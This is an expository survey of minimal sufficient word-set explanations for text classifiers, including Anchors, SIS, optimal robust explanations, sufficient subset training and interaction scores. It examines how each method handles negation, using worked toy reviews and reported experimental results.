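La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) used such programs in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. They say that allowing any replacement would usually make the explanation swell to the whole text, so they limit the replacements using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Words that the network treats alike tend to have similar embeddings. For each hidden word, they drew a box around the embeddings of its closest neighbours and required the label to stay the same everywhere inside the box.

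Even a small permitted change can be too large. When the researchers instead let each embedding move by a distance of 0.1, the explanation for "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the entire review. In *VeriX* (2022), which uses a similar definition for neural networks, the explanation is the whole input if changing any one part can alter the output, and it is empty if no permitted change can. The size of the explanation therefore depends on the permitted changes as well as on the model.

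Limiting the replacements can also remove negations from the test. La Malfa and colleagues used embeddings from sentiment training, which brings words with similar sentiment together. The nearest neighbours of "really" might then be "very" and "truly", so K would contain no text with "not" in that place. "Good" might pass the test on its own, but only because the texts that required a longer explanation are missing from K.

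The method helped to expose one mistake about negation. A small network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. La Malfa and colleagues concluded from the words in the explanation that the network had failed to combine "not" with "dreadful" and had counted "not" as a sign of a bad review.

They also applied their stricter test to sets from Anchors, a popular tool that looks for words that nearly always preserve the label when a language model replaces the rest. On film reviews, the sets for one type of network kept the label in 99.5% of the tool's own samples, but none passed the stricter test. For the other type, the sets kept the label in 99.6% of samples, and 12.5% of the sets passed. Both results can hold because a set fails the stricter test if even one replacement among thousands changes the label. The boxes also contain combinations of numbers that correspond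 to no word, so some failures may involve inputs that nobody could type.

Another drawback of a fixed number of places is that it rules out inserted words. "The food was not really good" has six words, so it isn't a completion of any part of the five-word review. But if K included longer texts, even the full review would not guarantee its own label, because "nobody thought the food was really good" contains all of it.

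One fix is to add a variable for each gap where somebody could insert words. The review has six gaps, counting both ends, all empty. An explanation could then include the fact that the gap between "was" and "really" is empty, which would make it more accurate but even longer.

### Accepting a set that usually works

Halpern's partial explanations drop the guarantee so that the sets can be shorter. Each context in K has a probability, and two numbers, α and β, measure how good the explanation is. In Chockler and Halpern's version, X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) if it meets weaker forms of the conditions on sufficiency and causes.

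1. Setting X to x makes φ true with probability at least β. In symbols, Pr({u in K : (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ}) ≥ β.
2. Among the contexts where X = x and φ already hold, the probability is at least α that some member of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ.

As before, X must be minimal, this time with α and β held fixed. There must also be at least one context in K where X = x and φ both hold.

For text, X = x is a set of words at particular positions and φ is the label. Suppose K contains only four reviews, all beginning "the food was". The next word is "really" with probability 0.9 or "not" with probability 0.1. The last word is "good" with probability 0.8 or "bad" with probability 0.2, whichever word comes before it. The classifier labels "really good" and "not bad" as positive, and "really bad" and "not good" as negative.

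| Words fixed | Chance of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.74 |
| really | 0.8 |
| good | 0.9 |
| really, good | 1 |
| not | 0.2 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| not, bad | 1 |

For the review that ends "really good", the word "good" is a partial explanation with goodness (1, 0.9). The 0.9 is the probability that "good" produces the label. The 1 is α, because this is the only positive review in K that contains "good", and changing "good" to "bad" makes it negative. An explanation that produces the label with certainty would also have to include "really".

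Monotonicity fails here, as it did for "not bad, just dreadful". For the review that ends "not bad", fixing "bad" lowers the chance of "positive" from 0.74 to 0.1, and fixing "not" as well raises it to 1. This happens because each added word narrows the range of texts under test. When only most of the texts have the right label, the narrower range may consist mainly of exceptions, which is impossible when all of them have it.

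This also makes the simple search fail. If the threshold is 0.7 and we consider only β, a search that starts with "not" and "bad" stops with both words, because dropping either one takes the chance below the threshold. But the empty set reaches 0.74, so the pair is not minimal. Bassan and colleagues prove that dropping words one at a time does not always lead to a minimal set when the explanation concerns one input and sufficiency is probabilistic.

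The empty set passes only because most reviews in K are positive anyway. Any α above 0 excludes it, since an empty set can't contain part of a cause, and leaves the pair "not, bad" as the only partial explanation at this threshold. Investigators therefore need to check α as well as β. Chockler and Halpern's proof that sufficiency implies a cause applies to the strict definition, and they say it has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations.

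Researchers also calculate the chance of the label in different ways. Chockler and Halpern take a context at random and write the chosen parts into it, while Bassan and colleagues consider only inputs that already contain them. The two calculations agree when words vary independently, as they do in this example, but neighbouring words in real text depend on each other. If "not" were more common before "good" than before "bad", Bassan and colleagues' calculation would give "good" a lower chance of a positive label than Chockler and Halpern's would.

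### Whose probabilities?

The 0.9 for "good" comes from assuming that "not" appears one time in ten. If "not" appeared half the time, "good" would give a positive label only half the time, even with the same model.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* that if a model's output can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. A set of words avoids this problem only if it fixes the output in every text that contains it, and such sets tend to be large. A short explanation of a text therefore usually depends on an assumption about which other texts are likely.

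Nguyen and colleagues propose having the model generate the alternative texts. Their test has four steps and works for explanations written as sentences as well as lists of words.

1. The model performs a task, such as predicting a diagnosis from a medical record.
2. The model explains its answer.
3. The model uses the explanation to write other inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. The model performs the task on these inputs, and the researchers compare the outputs with the original one.

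If the outputs differ widely from the original, the explanation left out something that mattered. Nguyen and colleagues found that the models' explanations were generally insufficient. They regard the test as favourable to the models, presumably because each model chooses its own alternatives. Larger and more accurate models did hardly any better. However, the models' internal activations contained enough information to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest.

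*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It asked language models to name the three factors that mattered most to an answer, then kept one factor at a time, removed the other changeable information, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The factors the models named were not reliably the three strongest.

The approach of Nguyen and colleagues replaces an investigator's arbitrary filler with text relevant to the model, but it may miss uncommon texts. If the explanation is that the reviewer called the food good, a model will probably write more praise and few sentences such as "the food was not good". The explanation could then pass without being tested against a negation. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have given a good explanation and then written poor alternatives.

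### Explaining a label by what is absent

"The food was really good" is positive partly because nothing in it negates "good". A list of words from the review can't include a word that isn't there, so it can show this only indirectly, by keeping "the", "was" and "really" in place.

Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty for a brain scan with the label "no tumour". Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so in scans of the general population, almost any single pixel could seem to explain the label. Most scans with that pixel have no tumour, and changing it along with certain others would produce the label "tumour". To prevent this, Chockler and Halpern keep the definition of a partial explanation but take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and they require α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation then has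 to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

The advice about probabilities also applies to text. "Not" is uncommon at any given place in a sentence, so "good" can look sufficient in randomly chosen texts for much the same reason as the single pixel. An investigator can make the test harder by choosing a K in which negations are common, such as pairs of reviews with and without "not".

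Knowledge of the subject also limits the search for both images and text. Chockler and Halpern point out that someone explaining why a seascape contains no cats can ignore the sea. For text, grammar can limit the search. In "I did not book, but the food was really good", the word "not" has no effect on "good", so an explanation need not account for changes to that part of the sentence.

But a negation is harder to rule out than a tumour. The net of healthy pixels that Chockler and Halpern suggest can have gaps because tumours have a minimum size. A negation can be as short as "no", so a net of words can have almost no gaps. In the five-word review, the net needed "the", "was" and "really" to rule out a negation of one word of praise.

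A scan also has pixels wherever a tumour could be, even when there is none, but a text has no token where somebody could have inserted "not". The definition therefore needs extra variables for the gaps between tokens. Words farther away can also reverse a phrase's meaning, as in "I wish I could say that the food was really good", and so can a later sentence, such as "At least, that is what they paid me to write."

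A search has slightly more guidance in text than in a scan without a tumour, because a negation of "good" is more likely to appear just before the word than three sentences away.

A person would probably explain the review's label by saying that the review calls the food good and nothing negates that. This treats negation as a single variable, like N in the causal account of short reviews, instead of spreading it over every word and gap. The explanation is short and covers both "not good" and "hardly anything was really good". But someone has to decide what counts as a negation, and the model may not treat the same words that way. If inserting "not" changes the model's label but inserting "hardly" doesn't, the variable describes how a person reads the review, not how the model classifies it.

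## What happened when minimal word sets were tried on text?

Researchers have looked for small sufficient sets of words since about 2018, mostly in film reviews and other short opinions. Some of their sets included both a negation and the word it reverses, as in "not bad". Others left the negation out, or included "not" only because the model had learned to treat it as a complaint. Most of this work predates 2025 and used networks far smaller than today's language models, so it is better evidence about the methods than about today's models.

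### Anchors

An anchor is a set of words that almost guarantees the model's label. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) required the label to stay the same in at least 95% of altered texts that still contain those words. They call the share of these texts that keep the label the anchor's precision.

The main example is "This movie is not bad", which a recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) labelled positive. The anchor was "not" and "bad". For a similar sentence with a negative label, it was "not" and "good". Both sets contain the negation and the word it reverses, as a good explanation of these sentences should.

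The search builds a set one word at a time.

1. It starts with the empty set and forms candidates by adding each word of the text.
2. It estimates the precision of each candidate. To do this, it replaces some of the other words with similar words of the same part of speech and runs the model on the results.
3. It spends most of its runs on candidates whose scores are too close to separate, then keeps the best ten.
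4. It adds another word to each of these and repeats the test.
5. Among the sets that reach 95%, it returns the one with the widest coverage, meaning the one that the largest share of altered texts contain.

Shorter sets usually have wider coverage, so the result tends to be small. But the search follows only ten candidates at a time, so it can miss a smaller set.

Anchors would also correctly handle "not bad, just dreadful", the toy review in which "bad" alone was wrongly accepted as an explanation. If each of the other words has a 50% chance of staying visible, "bad" preserves the negative label only 75% of the time, so it fails the 95% test, while "dreadful" always preserves the label.

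Ribeiro and colleagues present an anchor as a rule that if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the model will predict "positive" with a probability of at least 95%. Their test supports a narrower claim, because every altered sentence has the same length as the original and keeps both words in place, with "bad" right after "not". The test includes no sentence like "Bad acting, and not funny", a complaint that also contains both words.

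Two anchors can also conflict. "The plot is not good, but the acting is not bad" satisfies both rules above, which predict opposite labels. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that conflicts are possible but consider them unlikely, partly because every anchor has high precision. That argument is weak for text, because an anchor's precision is measured on variations of one sentence and is little evidence of how the rule performs on a different sentence containing the same words.

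They also tested whether anchors helped 26 students with some training in machine learning predict what a model would do. None of the tasks involved sentiment. The closest used a model that answers questions about pictures, where an anchor consists of words from the question. The model answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was "What". It gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" After seeing one anchor, students predicted the model's answers for only 32% of the questions about a picture, but 93% of those predictions were correct. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 72% of the questions, and 57.5% of those predictions were correct. Anchors therefore helped people recognise when they didn't know, but the study didn't test whether people read an anchor such as "not, bad" correctly.

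### How an anchor can lose its negation

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the Anchors program that most people use. By default, the program gives each word outside the set an even chance of being replaced with a filler token, instead of substituting similar words as the original paper describes. Lopardo and colleagues proved several results about an idealised version that checks every possible set, applied to classifiers that count words and ignore their order.

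One result concerns a classifier that accepts a text if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". Suppose a review contains each of these words once.

| Words kept | Share of altered texts that the classifier accepts |
|---|---|
| not | 75% |
| bad | 75% |
| good | 100% |
| not, bad | 100% |

The word "good" and the pair "not, bad" each guarantee the label, and the method returns "good" because it is shorter. The proof holds for any precision threshold. Lopardo and colleagues call this a satisfying property, since the method finds the smallest rule. "Good" is a correct minimal explanation, but a reader who sees only that word can't tell that the classifier also has a rule about "not" and "bad".

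An anchor can also omit a word that the classifier requires if the text repeats that word. If a classifier accepts only texts that contain both "very" and "good", the anchor normally includes both. But if "very" appears five times, at least one copy survives the random replacement with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, so the method can leave "very" out and still reach 95%. With four copies, the probability is about 94%, so the word stays in. Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch when they ran the real program.

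The proof also applies to "not" and "bad". If a classifier labels a text positive only when it contains both words, and a long review uses "not" five times and "bad" once, the anchor for the positive label is "bad" alone. This is the opposite of what a reader would expect, and it happens because "not" appears so often in the review.

Anchors can also miss negations in classifiers that add up fixed word scores. Lopardo and colleagues show that, under some conditions, the anchor for such a classifier contains only words that individually support the label, starting with those whose scores are largest after adjusting for rarity. If "not" and "bad" each count against a positive label, neither will appear in the anchor for that label. This reflects the model accurately, because a simple sum can't treat "not bad" as praise when both words count against it.

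Neural networks can combine words, but the anchors for several small networks were often similar to the top words in a ranking of single words. The researchers ranked words by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output, then compared the top-ranked words with the anchor. The average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.88 across three networks and three collections of reviews, where 0 means no shared words and 1 means identical sets. These networks also ignored word order, so they could not determine which word "not" modified.

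The real program is less predictable than the idealised version. In 100 runs on one review, the word "indie" appeared in four of the ten most common anchors, even though the researchers had set its classifier score to zero. Someone who found an unexpected "not" in an anchor would need to repeat the run before drawing a conclusion.

### Words left over after deletion

Other methods start with the whole text and remove words. In 2018, Shi Feng, Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's answer stays the same. One model could answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about Nikola Tesla. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with greater confidence. Like the scattered pixels that were enough for some image classifiers,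 "did" is sufficient for this model but meaningless to a person.

In 2019, Carter, Mueller, Jain and Gifford proposed sufficient input subsets (SIS), the text counterpart of the backward search that Carter and colleagues later used on images. SIS masks the words one by one, then restores them in reverse order until the model's confidence passes a chosen threshold. It sets the restored words aside and searches the rest for further sets.

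This order of removal gave the wrong answer, "dreadful", for the toy review "not dreadful, just bad". Anchors would do better here, because keeping "bad" preserves the negative label every time. Keeping "dreadful" preserves it only 75% of the time, since "not" is sometimes visible and reverses the label.

A filler can also make the search uninformative. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a recurrent network trained on IMDB film reviews. The network labelled "read book forget movie" positive, although the writer evidently preferred the book. It also labelled the standard filler token positive. If it labels a text made only of fillers positive too, the minimal sufficient set for this sentence is empty and doesn't explain the label.

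The paper avoids this by comparing the sentence with alternatives that have a negative label. It found that changing "read", "forget" or "movie" to "plate" would make the label negative, and concluded that the prediction was brittle because changing almost any word could reverse it. This is more useful than an empty set because it suggests that the model did not treat "forget movie" as a criticism. If it had, replacing "forget" should not have made the label negative.

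### A network that took "not" for a complaint

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that SIS tests words without the evidence against them. A few favourable words will easily produce a positive label when everything unfavourable is hidden. They therefore keep all the opposing evidence and look for which supporting phrases are enough to outweigh it.

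This change would fix the explanation of "not bad, just dreadful". "Bad" works against the negative label there, so it can't be in the set, and "dreadful" is enough to outweigh "not bad". The fix depends on correctly identifying which phrases support the label, and the method identifies them by scoring each phrase separately.

The method works on convolutional networks for text, in which small filters look for patterns of one to three words.

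1. It finds the phrase to which each filter responds most strongly.
2. It traces the output backwards through the network to score how much each phrase contributed to the label.
3. It switches off the filters for the supporting phrases, weakest first, until the label changes. The phrases that the network still needs form the sufficient set.
4. It also switches off supporting phrases to find any whose loss changes the label. These are the necessary phrases.

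The method switches off filters inside the network, so it doesn't have to put filler words into the text. But unlike black-box methods, it needs access to the network's internals.

In "soggy and not good", the phrase "not good" was both sufficient and necessary for the negative label. The model seems to have handled the negation correctly, but its results on other sentences make this doubtful. The table shows four variations the researchers tried.

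| Sentence | Label | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Not frightening in the least and barely comprehensible" | negative | "Not" was sufficient. |
| "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" | negative | The network relied on "not", which was necessary. |
| "Not bad and very comprehensible" | negative | The network relied on "not". |
| "frightening in the least and very realistic" | positive | "Very realistic" was sufficient and necessary. |

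The explanation shows that the network misclassified "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative because it treated "not" as a sign of a bad review whatever followed it. The method did not mark "not" as necessary in this sentence, perhaps because "bad" would have kept the label negative even without "not".

When a minimal word set contains "not", the model may have used it to reverse another word or counted it as an unfavourable word by itself. Both give the same label for "not good", so the set can't distinguish between them. Changing the sentence to "not bad" reveals the difference, because only a model that reverses "bad" will call it positive.

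Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze blame the small training set of 2,250 sentences and suggest adding more examples with "not" in similar contexts. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't retrain the network to check it. A year later, La Malfa and colleagues found the same fault in a different kind of network, which had labelled "not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative.

### Sets with a guarantee

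La Malfa and colleagues took the strict test they applied to anchors from their own method, which finds what they call optimal robust explanations. The user assigns a weight to each word, and the method finds the set with the lowest total weight that provably preserves the label under every permitted (nearby) replacement of the other words. If all the weights are equal, this is the smallest such set, which is a stronger condition than being minimal.

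One of their two algorithms learns from its failures.

1. It proposes a cheap set of words.
2. A verification program either proves that no permitted replacement of the other words changes the label, or returns one that does.
3. If it returns a replacement, every valid explanation must contain at least one of the words that changed. The algorithm records this as a requirement.
4. It proposes the cheapest set that meets all the requirements so far and goes back to step 2.

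The first set to pass must have the lowest cost, because every valid explanation meets the recorded requirements and no lower-cost set does. The other algorithm instead looks for the largest group of words that can vary freely.

The proofs take a lot of computation. The researchers tested small networks on 40 texts of at most 100 words each, from two collections of film reviews and one of tweets. The explanations were usually short and consistent with the label, but those for less accurate networks sometimes included words such as "film" and "and". A more accurate convolutional network correctly labelled the sentence with "not nearly as dreadful", so the mistake came from the particular network rather than the sentence.

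The method can also force a word into an explanation or keep it out. If no valid explanation exists without a word, changing that word alone can change the label. La Malfa and colleagues used this to find reviews whose label depended on people's names. The same test would work for "not", showing whether the label depends on it even where the smallest explanation leaves it out. However, the test considers only nearby replacements, and the words nearest to "not" in the network's representation may be other unfavourable words that leave the label unchanged.

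Because the method can be made to include chosen words, it can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that give it a guarantee. Most anchors needed this repair. For film reviews, at most 12.5% passed the strict test. For tweets, anchors for the two types of network had average precisions of about 97%, but only 7.5% and 5.4% of them passed.

Guarantees of this kind are not routine for large models. Bassan and colleagues note in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that researchers commonly obtain them for simpler models, such as decision trees, linear models and small neural networks.

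### Necessity and sufficiency scores for single words

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) scored each word for necessity and for sufficiency instead of searching for a set of words. They applied the method to hate speech detection. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for the label "hateful", because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because mentioning women isn't hateful.

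Let f be the classifier, y its label for the text, and c a variation of the text. In slightly simplified notation, the scores for a word w are

- necessity = P(f(c with w replaced) ≠ y | c contains w and f(c) = y), and
- sufficiency = P(f(c with w put back) = y | c lacks w and f(c) ≠ y).

To estimate necessity, the method removes random groups of words that include the word w and counts how often the label changes. To estimate sufficiency, it removes groups that don't include w and counts how often the label stays the same. A language model fills the gaps with phrases of one to seven tokens. The researchers trained this model only on harmless text so the filler would rarely be hateful.

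They compared six BERT classifiers on hateful sentences about women and about Muslims, then checked how the classifiers treated harmless sentences that mention the same groups. The table shows two classifiers trained to recognise abuse. Its last row gives SHAP scores, a common approximation of Shapley values.

| Measure for the word "Muslims" | Classifier trained on data from Founta and colleagues | Classifier trained on data from Davidson and colleagues |
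|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Necessity | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Harmless mentions labelled abusive | 78% | 22% |
| SHAP score | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The two classifiers have almost the same SHAP score, but one is far more likely to call a harmless sentence abusive. The sufficiency scores show this difference, which is good evidence that a single measure of importance misses useful information.

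The study provides less evidence about negation, because its reported results are for words that name groups. Balkır and colleagues also explain only the label "hateful". If a classifier correctly labels "I don't hate women" as harmless, the method produces no explanation, so it can't show that "don't" changed the label. And since each word has its own pair of scores, a reader would still have to work out that "don't" acts on "hate".

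The language model that fills in the template sometimes introduces a negation. Given a template that called a group "the dumbest people", it produced "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people." Such variations test a word in contexts that a fixed filler never creates, although the researchers found that the quality of the text was mixed.

### Training a model to choose its own words

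The most recent of these methods, which Bassan and colleagues call sufficient subset training (SST), changes the model instead of searching for a set afterwards. It gives the model a second output that scores each token from 0 to 1, and the tokens that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each text passes through the model twice.

1. In the first pass, the model predicts a label and chooses its set of tokens.
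2. The training program replaces all the other tokens.
3. In the second pass, the model predicts a label for the altered text.
4. The program adjusts the model to reduce three penalties together: one for a wrong label in the first pass, one for a different label in the second, and one for choosing many tokens.

The total penalty is L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card, where λ and ξ weight the second and third penalties. A larger ξ favours shorter sets, which may preserve the label less reliably. The procedure does not check that a set is minimal, or even sufficient, so the researchers measured how often the sets preserved the label on new texts.

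The researchers trained BERT models to judge IMDB film reviews and, in a second task called SNLI, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of SST replaced the tokens outside the selected set with BERT's mask token, and another replaced them with random tokens. The researchers compared the results with those of Anchors and SIS on ordinary BERT models. "Similar-word Anchors" is a version of Anchors that replaces words with similar ones.

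| Method | IMDB: average set size | IMDB: label kept with mask tokens | IMDB: label kept with random tokens | SNLI: average set size | SNLI: label kept with mask tokens | SNLI: label kept with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 10% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| Similar-word Anchors | 1.2% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 18% | 33.9% | 28.6% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
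| SST, mask tokens | 29.0% | 98.1% | not tested | 39% | 95.9% | not tested |
| SST, random tokens | 49.7% | not tested | 95.7% | 53.7% | not tested | 95.4% |

SST was much faster because the model produces the set along with its answer, in about a millisecond. SIS took 15 seconds per review, and Anchors did not finish within ten minutes on a fifth of the reviews. SST reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on both tasks, though training took about twice as much computation.

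SST's sets also preserved the label more often, but the advantage was small on film reviews when the filler was a mask token, and SIS almost matched it with smaller sets. The gap was large on SNLI, where Anchors did about as well as guessing among three labels. The SIS result on SNLI is puzzling because its search is supposed to stop only when the chosen words preserve the prediction. The search may have used different settings or a different filler from the final test.

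The comparison also involves different models. SST trained its models to handle masked text, while Anchors and SIS were applied to models without that training. Hase and colleagues had found that training on texts with missing words makes a model handle such texts better, so some of the gain may come from the training and not from a better choice of words. Running SIS on the SST models would help separate the two. SST also can't explain an existing model unless its owner is willing to replace it.

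### Why random replacement gave larger sets

The sets were larger on both tasks with random tokens, growing from 29% to about 50% of the text on film reviews. Bassan and colleagues suggest that random replacement is a harder test. A mask token is always the same, so the model can learn to treat it as a blank, but random tokens may happen to include praise, which the chosen words then have to outweigh.

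They illustrate this with a negative review. With mask tokens, the set included single words such as "don't" and "off". With random tokens, it included longer phrases such as "wandering off the tv" and "really hard". They call these "negating phrases", but the phrases express boredom or dislike and don't reverse any meaning. The only negation in the printed example is the "don't" in "Don't bother with it". The set for mask tokens includes "don't" without "bother", so the word could equally have come from "Don't miss it". The model had evidently learned to treat "don't" as unfavourable when mask tokens surround it.

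Random replacement is also a poor test of negation. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so if each is equally likely, the chance of drawing "not" for a particular place is about one in 30,000. The larger sets may keep the label from changing when stray words of praise appear, but they were almost never tested with a "not" placed where it would reverse the meaning.

The average size of these sets may depend as much on the threshold for including a word as on how many words the model needed. When Bassan and colleagues lowered the penalty for large sets in a test on handwritten digits, the average set settled at 50% of the image. They think the explanation output hardly changed from its random starting values, about half of which were above the threshold of 0.5. The text sets for random replacement, at 49.7% and 53.7%, are suspiciously close to the same figure. The printed phrases are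 sensible, though, so the model probably learned something about which words to choose.

Random replacement does not always lead to larger sets. On the digit images, with the standard settings, sets averaged 0.65% of the image with random filler and 23.7% with fixed black filler. For text, random filler gave the larger sets.

### Which sets included the negation?

Sets that contain a negation fall into two groups, depending on whether they also contain the word that it reverses.

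| Text | Label | Negation in the set | Word it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This movie is not bad" (Anchors) | positive | "not" | "bad" is included. |
| "soggy and not good" (convolutional network) | negative | "not" | "good" is included. |
| "Nah I haven't received my stimulus yet" (optimal robust explanation) | negative | "haven't" | "received" is missing. |
| "Don't bother with it" (SST, mask tokens) | negative | "don't" | "bother" is missing. |
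| "Not bad and very comprehensible" (convolutional network) | negative, wrongly | "not" | "bad" is missing. |
| A review with "good", "not" and "bad" (Anchors, by proof) | positive | none | Neither word is included. |

In the three texts where the set has the negation without the word it acts on, the label is negative. This fits a model that counts negations as unfavourable words, a shortcut that often works in reviews but fails on phrases like "not bad". Positive labels are more informative, because a model can't reach one by counting both "not" and "bad" as unfavourable. Researchers chose which examples to print, so the examples don't show how often each pattern occurs.

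The presence of "not" means more in a small set than in a large one. For a 200-word IMDB review, the average set would contain about 2 words with Anchors, 45 with SIS, 58 with SST using mask tokens and 99 with SST using random tokens. If "not" is one of two words, the search probably selected it for a reason, whereas a set containing half the review would include it half the time by chance.

Researchers testing current language models have mostly stopped searching for minimal sets. Basu and Chakraborty fixed the set's size in advance at 20% of the tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues examined explanations that the models wrote themselves. In a 200-word text, 20% is 40 words, enough to contain several negations without showing which word each one reverses.

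## Do groups of words and necessity tests repair the problem?

Both methods can repair the explanation of "not bad, just dreadful", the toy review in which "bad" alone was enough for the label "negative". A necessity test rules out "bad" because the review stays negative when an investigator masks that word. Grouping "not bad" into a single phrase also works, because the phrase is positive. But each method fails on other short texts, and neither works well when a negation is far from the words it reverses.

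### Requiring a set to be necessary as well

Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels a complete explanation if it is both sufficient and necessary for the label and has no strict subset that is both. The set is sufficient if it gets the original label on its own, and necessary if the rest of the input gets a different one. They developed the idea for images, but the definition also works for words. The table applies it to the toy review, in which "bad" scores −1, or +1 after a visible "not", and "dreadful" scores −2.

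| Set | Label of the set alone | Label of the rest | Complete explanation of "negative"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | negative | negative | no, not necessary |
| dreadful | negative | positive | yes |
| not, bad | positive | negative | no, neither sufficient nor necessary |
| not, dreadful | negative | negative | no, not necessary |
| bad, dreadful | negative | neutral | no, "dreadful" is enough |

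"Dreadful" is the only complete explanation, and it is correct. The definition also gives the right word, "bad", for "not dreadful, just bad", where removing words one at a time had left "dreadful".

The label of the rest is also informative. Here it is "positive", from which a reader can infer that the remaining words are mild praise. For a photograph of a ladybug, the classifier labelled the rest of the image "leaf beetle".

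Necessity, like sufficiency, is not monotone. Masking "dreadful" makes the review positive, but masking "not" as well makes it negative again, because "bad" then counts as a complaint. This can mislead a search. Kelly and Chockler's program adds pixels in order of responsibility until the chosen pixels produce the label on their own and the remaining pixels no longer do. "Bad" and "dreadful" both have a responsibility of 1, so the same program applied to words might add "bad" first, then add "dreadful" and return both.

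### Where necessity stops helping

A complete explanation can still leave out a negation that affected the label. In "He is never not late", "late" is both sufficient and necessary, so it is a complete explanation. But it omits "never" and "not", which are each necessary too.

Another difficulty is that reviewers often make the same point several times. Suppose the toy review reads "not bad, just dreadful and boring", and "boring" also scores −2. Masking either "dreadful" or "boring" alone leaves the label unchanged, because the other word keeps it negative. The complete explanation is now "dreadful, boring". If a long review contained ten phrases that could each keep the label negative whatever else was masked, every complete explanation would need all ten.

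A worse problem appears when one of the repeated points contains a negation. Suppose a reviewer writes "Superb food, not bad value", and "superb" scores +2. "Superb" is sufficient for "positive", but it isn't necessary, because "not bad" is also positive. To make the set necessary, we only need to add one word from "not bad". This produces two complete explanations, "superb, not" and "superb, bad". Neither makes sense to a reader, and the second includes "bad" as part of the reason for a positive label.

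Complete explanations can also be large in images. In Kelly and Chockler's tests, sufficient sets from ReX averaged about 4% of the picture, while complete explanations that also matched the classifier's original confidence averaged about 53%. Necessity accounts for only part of this difference, since matching the confidence takes extra pixels. For one photograph of a washbasin, the classifier's confidence was 0.60 for the whole picture, 0.04 for a sufficient set and 0.76 for a complete explanation. Matching the original 0.60 took 82% of the picture.

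### Measuring how two words combine

"Superb, bad" goes wrong because the definition treats "not" and "bad" as separate parts. An interaction score measures what two words do together beyond their separate effects. If f is the model's output for a partly masked text, then

interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither).

With everything else masked, the interaction between "not" and "bad" is 1 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 2. It is also 2 when "dreadful" is visible, since −1 − (−2) − (−3) + (−2) = 2. The interaction between "not" and "dreadful" is 0, so the scores show that "not" acts on "bad" but doesn't affect "dreadful".

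This works only if f can vary by degrees, like the total or a probability. Suppose the investigator sees only the label and counts "negative" as 1 and anything else as 0. With "dreadful" visible, the review is negative in all four cases, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

Pairs aren't always enough either. In "He is never not late", "late" contributes −1, and its interactions with "never" and "not" are +2 each. These add up to +3, but the sentence scores −1. The difference of −4 is an interaction among all three words. A review of 200 words has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, so testing them all takes a lot of computation.

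### An early method that looked inside the network

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, which avoids masking by tracing a phrase's contribution through the network. The method was designed for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that keeps a running memory of the text.

1. The investigator chooses a phrase.
2. At each word, the method splits the memory into a part that comes only from the phrase and a part that involves anything else.
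3. An LSTM often multiplies two internal values. The method expands each product and credits the phrase only with terms that come entirely from it.
4. The phrase's share of the final memory gives its score.

Murdoch and colleagues measured negation by subtracting the scores of the negating word and the words it negated from the score of the whole phrase. On film reviews, this clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting". With masking, the scores for the two kinds of phrase overlapped around zero, so many negations were missed.

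Contextual decomposition also handled "used to be my favorite", a complaint with no negating word. It scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. In a broader test, the researchers looked for long passages whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's label and measured how well each method separated the favourable ones from the unfavourable. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, and the others scored between 0 and 0.61.

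The negation test covered only phrases of fewer than ten words with the negation in the first two words, so it doesn't show whether the method works when the negation is far from the words it affects. The scores are also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method can make errors when it divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words. The calculation also relies on the structure of LSTMs and on access to their internals, so it can't be applied directly to today's commercial language models.

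### Finding interactions among hundreds of words

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) introduce SPEX, a method that needs only the model's outputs, with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" alone is not positive. SPEX instead gave a positive score to the pair.

It avoids testing every group of words by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

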